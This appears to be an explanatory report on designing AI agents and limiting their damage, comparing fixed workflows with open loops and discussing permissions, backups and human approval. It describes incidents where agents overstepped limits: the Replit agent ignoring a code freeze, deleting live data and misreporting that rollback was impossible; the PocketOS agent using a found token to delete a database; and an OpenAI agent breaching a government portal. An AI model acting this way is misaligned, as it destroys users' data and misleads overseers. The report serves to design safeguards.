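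In the open loop, the model chooses every step and decides when it has finished, while code only runs the tools and enforces limits. The model can make any of the mistakes above, and it can also skip a step, repeat one or stop too early. Anthropic considers it crucial for the agent to get real results at each step, such as test output, so that it can judge its progress. Anthropic also warns that loops cost more and that their errors can compound.

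Engineers often nest these patterns. One branch of a router can contain an open loop, and a loop can call a fixed chain as a single tool.

### One refund, handled twice

Suppose an online shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. Customers who change their minds get back the price of the item, and customers whose item arrived damaged also get back the delivery charge. A customer writes that a $40 kettle, delivered 12 days ago for $6, arrived cracked.

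| Step | Workflow | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | The customer picks it from a list and code loads it | The model searches the customer's orders and picks one |
| Identify the reason | The model chooses "damaged", "unwanted" or "other" | The model interprets the message |
| Apply the 30-day rule | Code compares two dates | The model compares the dates, following the policy in its prompt |
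| Set the amount | Code adds $40 and $6 | The model works out the amount |
| Pay | Code issues the refund and records it | The model calls a refund tool with an order number and an amount |
| Reply | The model drafts the text and code inserts the amount | The model writes the whole reply |

**Errors.** In the workflow, the model can misjudge the customer's reason or write a poor reply. If it mistakes "damaged" for "unwanted", the customer loses $6. In the open loop, it can also pick the wrong order, miscount the days, refund $400 instead of $46, or pay twice because the confirmation of the first payment never arrived. It can also tell the customer that the money is on its way without calling the refund tool.

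Suppose the model gets the reason right 97% of the time in both designs. In the loop it must also choose the order, apply the rule, set the amount and make the payment, with a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the loop handles about 93% of requests correctly (0.97 × 0.99⁴). That is about 68 mistakes in 1,000 requests, compared with 30 for the workflow. The gap would narrow if the model corrected some of its errors, but the loop's worst mistakes would still be larger than the workflow's.

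The workflow's code can be wrong too, and it then repeats the same mistake every time. If a programmer writes "fewer than 30 days" instead of "30 days or fewer", the shop refuses every customer who writes on day 30. The guide from Salesforce describes less obvious problems in the company's own scripting language. One block of code runs before the model does anything and again after every tool call and every new message, so a refund placed there could go out several times for one request. Another block, meant for checks after the model has replied, doesn't run if an action displays its result directly to the customer.

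**Cost.** The workflow calls the model twice, with a short prompt each time. The loop needs at least four calls to search the orders, open the right one, issue the refund and write the reply. Suppose the policy and tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each step adds 500. Each call resends the whole prompt, so the four calls process 15,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 1,000 for the workflow. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored from an earlier call, according to its *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which cuts the loop's bill to the equivalent of about 5,550 tokens. That is still more than five times the workflow's bill, but a single wrong refund could easily cost more than the difference over many requests.

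**Testing.** An engineer can test the workflow's refund rule in a fraction of a second with orders delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago, and the results will be the same every time. The model's part of the workflow needs a separate test, but a few hundred old messages with known reasons would be enough. To test the loop, the engineer has to simulate the shop and the customer, run each conversation several times and check the final state of the orders and payments. Changing one sentence in the loop's instructions could affect any of its decisions, so the engineer then has to rerun the whole test.

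**Unusual requests.** Suppose the customer ordered two kettles, one of which is cracked, and wants to cancel a matching toaster that hasn't shipped yet. The workflow should label this "other" and pass it to a clerk. It may instead choose "damaged" and refund both kettles, because its designer assumed people return whole orders. If it has the tools, a model in an open loop can look at the items, refund only the cracked kettle and cancel the toaster.

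The same flexibility can work against the shop. A customer who writes on day 45 may claim that a staff member promised an exception. The workflow checks only the date, so it refuses even if the promise was real. The model in the loop might check the account notes and find the promise, or it might accept the claim without checking.

The value of this flexibility depends on how many requests are unusual. A clerk can handle them if they are 3% of the total, but at 40% the workflow leaves much of the work to clerks, and the case for a model-directed loop is much stronger.

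### Moving rules into the tools

The shop could combine these two designs by running an open loop but giving the model a refund tool that accepts only an order number, an item and a reason. Code inside the tool would check the date, calculate the amount and block repeat payments. The model could still pick the wrong item or reason, but it could not invent an amount. Anthropic's guide points in this direction. It uses refund requests as an example of routing, but it also calls customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents, partly because code can handle actions such as issuing a refund.

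When Anthropic built a coding agent, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file paths after it had moved to another folder, because the tool accepted paths relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it flawlessly.

*HEPTAPOD* (2025) gives a more dramatic example from physics. It tested whether an agent using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, could simulate particle collisions and reconstruct a hypothetical particle from the results. With tools built for the task, the agent got the right answer in 7 of 10 runs. With only general tools and instructions for running the programs, it never got the right answer. It had to pass entire scripts through its tool calls, which were often malformed, and when the simulation did run, it analysed the results incorrectly.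 Ten runs of one task is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The purpose-built tools didn't prevent errors of judgment, since the agent completed the whole simulation in all ten of those runs but still got three answers wrong.

### What engineers have put into production

Most working systems in 2025 were closer to the workflow than to the open loop. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, the leading models at the time.

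In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had defined the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system, which helps with insurance approvals for medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works on its own within each stage. Many of these systems similarly combine a fixed sequence with some freedom inside each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits. That agent converts code for newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, in a sandbox where automatic tests check the result.

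In the survey, 60 people with deployed systems reported how many "steps or cycles" their systems can run before needing user input. Of these, 68% chose ten or fewer, and 47% chose four or fewer. In interviews, teams attributed such limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the model's plans and the need for speed.

Respondents reported the maximum number of steps, so these percentages don't show how long a typical run is. One respondent might count every tool call as a step, while another might count a whole stage. Respondents also weren't asked who chooses the steps, so a fixed chain of eight calls and an open loop that must stop after eight would produce the same answer. The 68% is evidence that people check in often, but only the interviews show directly that engineers fix the sequence.

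The interviews and the survey conflict on how common frameworks are. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had built their systems without one, including two that had started with a framework and abandoned it before production. Teams said that frameworks fitted poorly with their own data systems, that the basic loop was simple to write, and that company security rules sometimes barred outside software. In the survey, 61% of respondents used a framework, but fewer than 30 people answered that question. The samples may explain the difference. Three quarters of the interviewed teams came from late-stage or mature organizations, while the researchers recruited survey respondents partly through an online course and meetups. Large companies may be better able to build systems without a framework.

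Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep control. The interviews support this as an account of the teams' intentions, but they can't show that the tradeoff worked, because the study covers only systems that reached a pilot or production. Nobody counted the workflows that failed earlier or compared their failure rate with that of open loops. When the researchers added prototypes and research projects to the sample, they also found that systems could run more steps, and they suggest this is because teams tighten the limits before deployment. But they compared different systems at one time and didn't follow any from prototype to launch, and research projects may run longer because they have different purposes.

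The sample has other limits. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 60 respondents, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers present their findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

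The study also doesn't report how often a workflow would have been enough. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or human work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging systems they had helped build.

### Has autonomy risen since 2025?

Coding tools give the best evidence that people now let agents run longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so new users with smaller jobs could account for the decline.

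Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Another model estimated these shares from the transcripts. Claude Code is a model-directed agent, but it still returns to its user often, and its average of ten actions would fit within the limit that most of Pan and colleagues' respondents reported.

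The figures probably understate the autonomy of the most independent agents because they exclude sessions with no human participant, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use.

Evidence from companies shows less change. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. Seven companies used assistants in production, four had agents with narrow jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and one had several agents sharing the work. No company reported agents that build complete software from a general description.

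Four of the 12 companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. One of them, which works under safety regulation, had a set of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged their severity and produced a table of requirements. It could not use the system for safety work because it would have had to document firm limits on the system's behavior, and it had none to document because the model varied from run to run. Better average performance alone would not solve this problem. By contrast, a company with narrow code-review agents reported that it now fixed bugs in hours instead of days or weeks.

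These studies suggest that the most autonomous uses have advanced faster than ordinary business practice, but none followed the same systems over time, and they cover different kinds of work. They also predate Claude Code's switch to automatic screening by default in August 2026 and the much stronger models released that autumn, so typical autonomy may have risen a good deal since, at least in coding.

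### When the scaffold becomes obsolete

The main objection to fixed steps is that they encode an engineer's beliefs about what a model can't do. As models improve, some of those beliefs become false, but the code that depends on them keeps running.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early when it was near the limit of its context window. The company's engineers changed the scaffold to reset the model's context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't finish early in this way, so the resets became unnecessary.

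Scaffolding designed for an older model can also keep a better one from performing as well as it could. Many scaffolds return the full result of every tool call to the model, even when the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter these results, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic also tested letting models summarize their own earlier work on BrowseComp. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Rejecting the feature after trying it with Sonnet 4.5 would have been reasonable, but the decision would have been wrong for Opus 4.6 a few months later. Anthropic sells these models and ran the tests itself, but an engineer can check for this effect by removing part of the scaffold and testing again.

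Independent comparisons on coding tasks show the same trend. Agentless, a 2024 system, fixed bugs in three set stages: finding the faulty code, writing a repair, and checking it. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), this worked better than letting an agent make its own plan. With newer models, the choice of scaffold matters less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a standard set of bug reports, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. This comparison is rough because the later range covers just three scaffolds and mixes two models, but one of those scaffolds was deliberately minimal, and the system using it scored 76.8%.

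In machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that extra structure often made strong models worse. This structure included planned searches through many possible solutions and separate models for planning and execution. Weaker models still benefited from it. A company that uses a small, cheap model may therefore need structure that it could leave out with a leading model.

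*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the hypothesis that the first few tools generally raise the success rate sharply, while later additions mainly improve safety and convenience. Some results don't fit this hypothesis. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models benefited less from a richer scaffold on bug fixing but more on open-ended work across a whole code base. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test by Starace in which changing only the scaffold moved a model's score on GAIA by up to 28 percentage points. Scaffolds still matter, and their effect depends on the task.

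These comparisons also measure average success rates, but engineers often choose a workflow for other reasons, such as getting the same result every time or showing an auditor which steps took place. A model-directed agent that matches a workflow's average score may still be less consistent and harder to audit.

The objection applies much more to some parts of a scaffold than to others. Clearing Sonnet 4.5's memory compensated for a weakness in that model, so it became useless when the weakness disappeared. The shop's 30-day rule is a decision about money, and it would still apply if the model never made a mistake. The three categories in the shop's workflow fall somewhere in between, since they may exist because an earlier model confused longer lists, in which case a newer one could work with twenty categories or without any. An engineer who reviews the scaffold with each new model should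 expect to delete many of the parts that compensate for weaknesses and few of the rules.

### The cost of upkeep

Workflows also need maintenance when the business changes. If the shop starts selling gift cards, which have no delivery date, a programmer has to add a branch. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) chose an open loop over a fixed sequence partly because a specialist who can't program can edit written instructions. But adding a sentence about gift cards to the instructions might also change how the model treats vouchers, and someone has to test it to find out.

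New models cause problems in both designs. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolds and tests become tied to a particular model's behavior, so switching to a better model can break a working system. One team kept old models running alongside their replacements for this reason. A workflow with several model calls has several prompts to adjust, although an engineer can usually see which step broke. In a loop, a new model may take different steps from the start.

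Anthropic's 2024 guide reserved agents for open-ended problems, but in March 2026 the company advised engineers to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split the job into a workflow only if the agent can't do it reliably. This makes sense as models improve, because a trial takes little work and shows which steps the agent gets wrong. The advice could be dangerous if engineers judge reliability from a few trials, since a fault that affects one refund in a hundred will usually not appear in ten tests.

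Other researchers propose using an agent to discover the steps and then fixing them in code. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a model the records of successful runs and has it write an ordinary program that calls the same tools. Another model then revises the program until five rounds in a row bring no improvement. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) goes further and proposes putting such workflows through design, testing and staged release before people use them. According to the paper, this could take far more time and money than letting an agent improvise. Its hypothesis is that many users could share one workflow and so spread the cost. Sharing would probably work better for tasks that many people do in the same way, such as returning a kettle, than for tasks that differ from person to person, such as planning a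 holiday.

### When each design is the better choice

A workflow is the better choice when people already know the right steps and a rule must hold every time. Loan decisions, payments and refunds are typical examples, because the same request should get the same answer and someone may later have to explain it. A workflow makes even more sense when there are many similar requests, since the cost of writing and testing the code is spread over all of them and the savings on model calls add up.

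An open loop is better when nobody can write down the steps beforehand, the result is easy to check, and mistakes are easy to undo. Finding the cause of a software bug has all three properties if the agent works on a copy of the code. Open-ended research has only the first. A loop may be the only practical design for it, but someone has to read the sources. If the steps are unknown and a mistake would be permanent, neither design is safe to run unattended. The agent can investigate and propose an action, but a person should decide whether to take it.

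Many jobs contain both kinds of work. The shop could keep its workflow for ordinary refunds and give the messages labelled "other" to an open loop, with a refund tool that enforces the rules in code. If the loop handles one kind of request hundreds of times in the same way, an engineer can turn that path into a new branch of the workflow. When a better model becomes available, the engineer can test whether the old branches are still needed.

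## Limiting the damage an agent can do

Engineers can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes even when they can't predict which steps it will get wrong. The shop's refund tool limited the damage from wrong payments because code set the amount, regardless of the model's output. Engineers can limit deletions, spending and access to other systems in the same way. Most of their methods follow from least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security that a system should have only the access its current task needs.

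Writing "never delete anything" in the agent's instructions is much less work than restricting its database permissions, but it protects the data only if the model recognizes every time that the rule applies and follows it. Suppose a model follows the rule on 99.9% of the occasions when a deletion looks useful. Over 2,000 such occasions, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If the agent's credentials don't permit deletion, the database rejects every attempt, even when the model fails to apply the rule.

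In two well-known accidents with coding agents, the agent had written instructions to hold back and a credential that let it go ahead anyway.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a service that lets people build an app by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the SaaStr community for founders of software companies, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app this way. SaaStr later published its own account of what happened.

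Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text in a prompt, and the agent went on changing code. When some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased the live records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and the public app, which Lemkin's team had not realized.

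The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025), and Replit had already introduced checkpoints that save an app's code and data together, which its database supplier Neon describes. SaaStr calls the agent's claim deception but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may only have guessed. Either way, an agent's report is not reliable evidence of whether data it has just deleted can be restored.

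In a July 20 post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began giving each app separate development and live databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported four days after his post that the change was in beta.

That separation would have prevented the loss, since the same commands would have emptied a test database instead. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to replace the agent's credential with one that gave it read-only access to the database and the code. Replit announced a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss the app with the agent without risking changes, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

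### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

Later accounts of the PocketOS accident confuse the companies involved. Anthropic made the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the coding tool that ran it, and Railway was the hosting company that stored PocketOS's database. ABC News's report, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's product, which it is not. The best sources are the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and a Railway employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

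1. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token, a digital key to Railway's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
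4. It used the token to send a single command, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's backups disappeared from view as well, because the same command also deleted the backups attached to the volume.
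6. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of.
7. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive contacted Crane and had the data restored within 30 minutes. The company keeps off-site backups for disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

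The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but if this one is right, a rule against deleting live data would not have helped, because the model had misjudged which data was live. The rule the agent said it had broken also did not cover the deletion. It forbade destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code, and `volumeDelete` is not a git command. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

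Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but concedes that Railway's token creation process made the broadest one the easiest to get.

Both can be largely right, because they mean different kinds of limit. Railway's tokens can be restricted to a workspace or project, while Crane wanted to restrict which actions a token allows. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete its database. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the accident at step 4.

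Delayed deletion would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but not those deleted through its API. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a customer had deleted the wrong live volume with the same API command. A Railway employee replied in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that the API skipped the 48-hour window and that the deletion was permanent. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, so the same window would have been more than enough.

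Railway has since extended the delay to its API and to the backups. In August, a user accidentally deleted a database service but was able to reattach the volume with its data intact, and Railway had emailed a link to cancel the deletion (egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*).

### Narrower access

Least privilege stops an agent from misusing permissions that its task doesn't require. But someone has to work out beforehand which permissions the task does require, and the agent gets stuck if they leave one out. For example, an agent that may only edit domains can't restart the web server after a bad edit.

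The PocketOS agent got past this kind of limit by finding a key that nobody had given it. An agent can use any credential in any file it can read, so an engineer who checks only the agent's settings will underestimate its privileges.

Short-lived credentials reduce that risk, because an agent that finds an expired key cannot use it. Railway now offers AI tools a connection in which the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and no token is stored on the computer's disk. But expiry can interrupt a long unattended job, and it does not prevent misuse while the key is valid. A one-hour token would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took less than a minute.

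An agent with read-only access can't change anything. Ellipsis, which sells coding agents, gives the example of an agent that investigates a fault by reading server logs with a read-only key. Its agents can also propose changes to a program, but the code host stops them from adding those changes directly to the main version, and they lack the administrator rights to turn that protection off. If such an agent finds the cause of an outage at night, it still has to wake someone to fix it. An agent with read-only access to customer records can still leak them if it can also send messages.

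If a bug breaks the read-only mode in an agent's scaffold, a database that rejects the agent's changes still works. Cursor's Plan Mode, for example, is supposed to keep the agent read-only until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in its enforcement in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop. Crane had lost a database and was building a case against Cursor, but the reason for enforcing limits outside the scaffold doesn't depend on this example.

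### Sandboxes and separate systems

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a temporary virtual computer, where an agent can install software, run unfinished code and delete files without touching a live system. It protects against mistakes that nobody thought to forbid, which makes it the best choice for open-ended work such as debugging. A coding agent may need almost a full computer. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, lists some of the difficulties of providing them: a company may need many at short notice, doesn't want to pay for idle ones, and has to restore an agent's earlier work quickly when it resumes. An agent in a sandbox can't find faults that appear only with real customers or data. If a sandbox contains a working key to the live database, it doesn't protect that database.

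Separating test and live systems applies the same idea to a whole service. This would have saved Lemkin's data, but PocketOS already had a staging environment, and the token also worked on the live system. The software must also correctly identify which system is live. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation misidentified which parts were real and erased the live site and a database with years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

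Separation also takes time, because someone has to keep the test system similar to the live one and move finished changes across. Moving changes can also carry mistakes into the live system. If an agent writes an update that deletes a table, and nobody notices because the test data contains nothing important, the update will delete the live table too.

Engineers can also leave the dangerous command out of the tools they give an agent. Version 8 of Prisma, which is software for working with databases, has no command for resetting a database (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). Developers who often empty test databases lose a convenient shortcut. Omitting the command stops an agent from choosing a reset as the quickest way past an error, but only while the agent has no other way to reach the database. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safer dashboard by calling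 the API directly. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, or ignore the tools altogether if it finds an old key, so Abdelwahab's claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Undoing mistakes and capping losses

Delayed deletion and separate backups let the agent keep working as before, so they reduce its usefulness much less than access restrictions do. This makes them sensible safeguards to add first, even though they don't prevent the agent from making mistakes.

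With delayed deletion, the customer keeps paying to store data that nobody wants, and anyone who must erase personal data promptly has to wait. Someone also has to notice a mistaken deletion before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

The delay also doesn't protect against data being deleted from inside a database. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's tables this way asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS had received. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", since Railway's safeguards apply to deletions of whole volumes. To the hosting company, a command that erases tables looks like normal use of the database.

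A backup can cover that case if the agent can't reach it. Crane complained that Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so one command removed both. A copy in another account, under a credential that never appears on the agent's machine, survives anything the agent does to the original. However, it takes up storage and is one more place customer data can leak from. The copy also needs to be recent. Restoring from a nightly backup loses at most a day of bookings, while PocketOS's copy was three months old and left its customers rebuilding three months of them. A company should occasionally restore a backup as a test instead of relying on the agent's report that it works.

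A payment may be impossible to reverse, so a spending limit has to apply before the money is sent. Suppose a shop caps its agent at $100 per refund and $1,000 per day. If the model enters $400 instead of $46, the payment system rejects the refund. If a fault makes the agent pay the same $46 repeatedly, the daily cap stops it after 21 payments, at a loss of at most $966. The daily cap counts legitimate refunds too, so it also blocks honest customers on the busiest day after Christmas. The shop can raise it for that week, as long as the agent can't raise it itself. A similar cap on computing costs stops an agent that keeps retrying an impossible task.

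### When the damaged system belongs to someone else

None of the backups and delays above would have helped with OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, because OpenAI didn't own the system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. It then read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient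 records, personal information or credentials.

A token with narrower permissions would have made no difference, because the agent didn't use a token. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of permitted websites, but a public portal of Medicare statistics is an obvious site to permit for this task. A stricter design would give the agent a tool that can only search and download published tables, or saved copies of them, and can't send any other requests to the server. The agent would then miss any source that nobody had prepared, which matters in open-ended research.

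The breach also went unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a retrospective review, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the event. A 48-hour undo window doesn't help an organization that takes weeks to find out what its agent did.

### What incident counts cannot show

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished edit of its reality series *The Challenge Sverige* and concluded that a person had deleted it, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, had reported on October 14, 2026, that an AI agent deleted the edit weeks before the premiere. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated that report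 the next day, though Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had already described the agent's role as disputed. The raw footage survived, but TV4 had to have the series recut and moved it to 2027.

TV4 investigated its own programme, so its conclusion is not independent, but it is better evidence than anonymous sources. Counting agent accidents from that week's headlines would have given a total that was one too high. A working backup would have saved the edit no matter who deleted it.

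Corrections reach incident databases slowly, if at all. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data that weekend. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page qualifies its PocketOS entry with "reportedly", but it too relies on press reports.

Even a perfect list of accidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted something and didn't. Ten deleted databases would mean one failure per 1,000 sessions if there had been 10,000 sessions, and one per million if there had been ten million. A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because sessions have become safer if reported accidents double while use quadruples.

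OpenAI's disclosures come closest to providing the number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate. The company found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of test and training runs, and in October it disclosed four more incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. If such a review found 20 incidents in one billion runs, the resulting figure of one in 50 million would be nearly meaningless as a failure rate, because the review could count only the incidents it detected, and many of the runs may never have had a chance to touch an outside system.

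The count also depends on who is looking for incidents. In September, the outside research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity on other government sites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

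Publicity also distorts the record. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on April 13 called it their own mistake and got one reply on a support forum. Crane's post about an agent that sent the same command got more than 6.8 million views. When an accident is prevented because an agent lacks a permission, there is no story to publish, so the published cases come disproportionately from systems with weak controls. Security vendors collect many of these cases, and other software companies also use them to promote products. Madden's article, for example, opens with agents wiping databases and presents Prisma 8 as the remedy. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, but it gives the companies a reason to look for frightening ones and no reason to count uneventful runs.

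Single cases are still good evidence of how a failure can happen. The PocketOS case showed that a forgotten token can give an agent working in a test system access to a live one, and a company can search its own files for such tokens without knowing how often this occurs. Removing a permission that no task uses has almost no downside, so even a very low failure rate justifies it. The rate matters much more when a control takes away something useful, such as an agent's ability to repair a server at night. To decide whether to apply such a control, a company needs records of its own agent's runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

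## Human approval and automatic checks

Narrow permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database, but an agent allowed to issue refunds will still sometimes issue a wrong one within its limits. To catch such an error, a person or a program has to judge the action itself, before it takes effect or soon enough afterwards to undo it.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose a coding agent is adding gift cards to an online shop. An engineer can supervise it in five ways, each with its own blind spot:

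| The engineer's role | What the engineer sees | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or edit at a time | Steps that look harmless singly but add up to the wrong result |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | Mistakes in carrying them out |
| Approving only risky actions | Payments, deletions, changes to the live shop | Anything wrongly sorted as safe |
| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | Anything faster than the engineer's reaction |
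| Reviewing the finished work | The complete result | Harm already done on the way |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so can't catch a wrong value the agent later passes to a tool. Watching the agent has limits too, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and an observer would have had to recognize the command almost instantly.

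People seem to engage with plans. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Part of the difference may be that a plan raises more questions of taste than a single action such as listing files. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers approved 82% of plans in HULA, a system that requires them to approve a list of planned file changes. It cautions that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan, and that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

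Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a form of this misplaced trust among 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Several assumed that the agent had followed the plan, so they judged the code partly by how good the plan looked. The developers rarely watched agents live. They discussed reviewing finished code more than any other form of supervision. This was hard because they hadn't written the code, and some felt they had to read it all again after each correction.

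A reviewer also has to look at the work, not only the agent's summary. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in real coding sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by calling it finished too early.

If the only review comes at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In a 30-step task with an error at step 5, the agent wastes 25 more steps before anyone notices, compared with five if someone checks every ten steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks to minimize the total time spent confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In their test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with one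 check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. People in earlier interviews didn't want to check every step either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure attention, a researcher has to insert a request that people should refuse.

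Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

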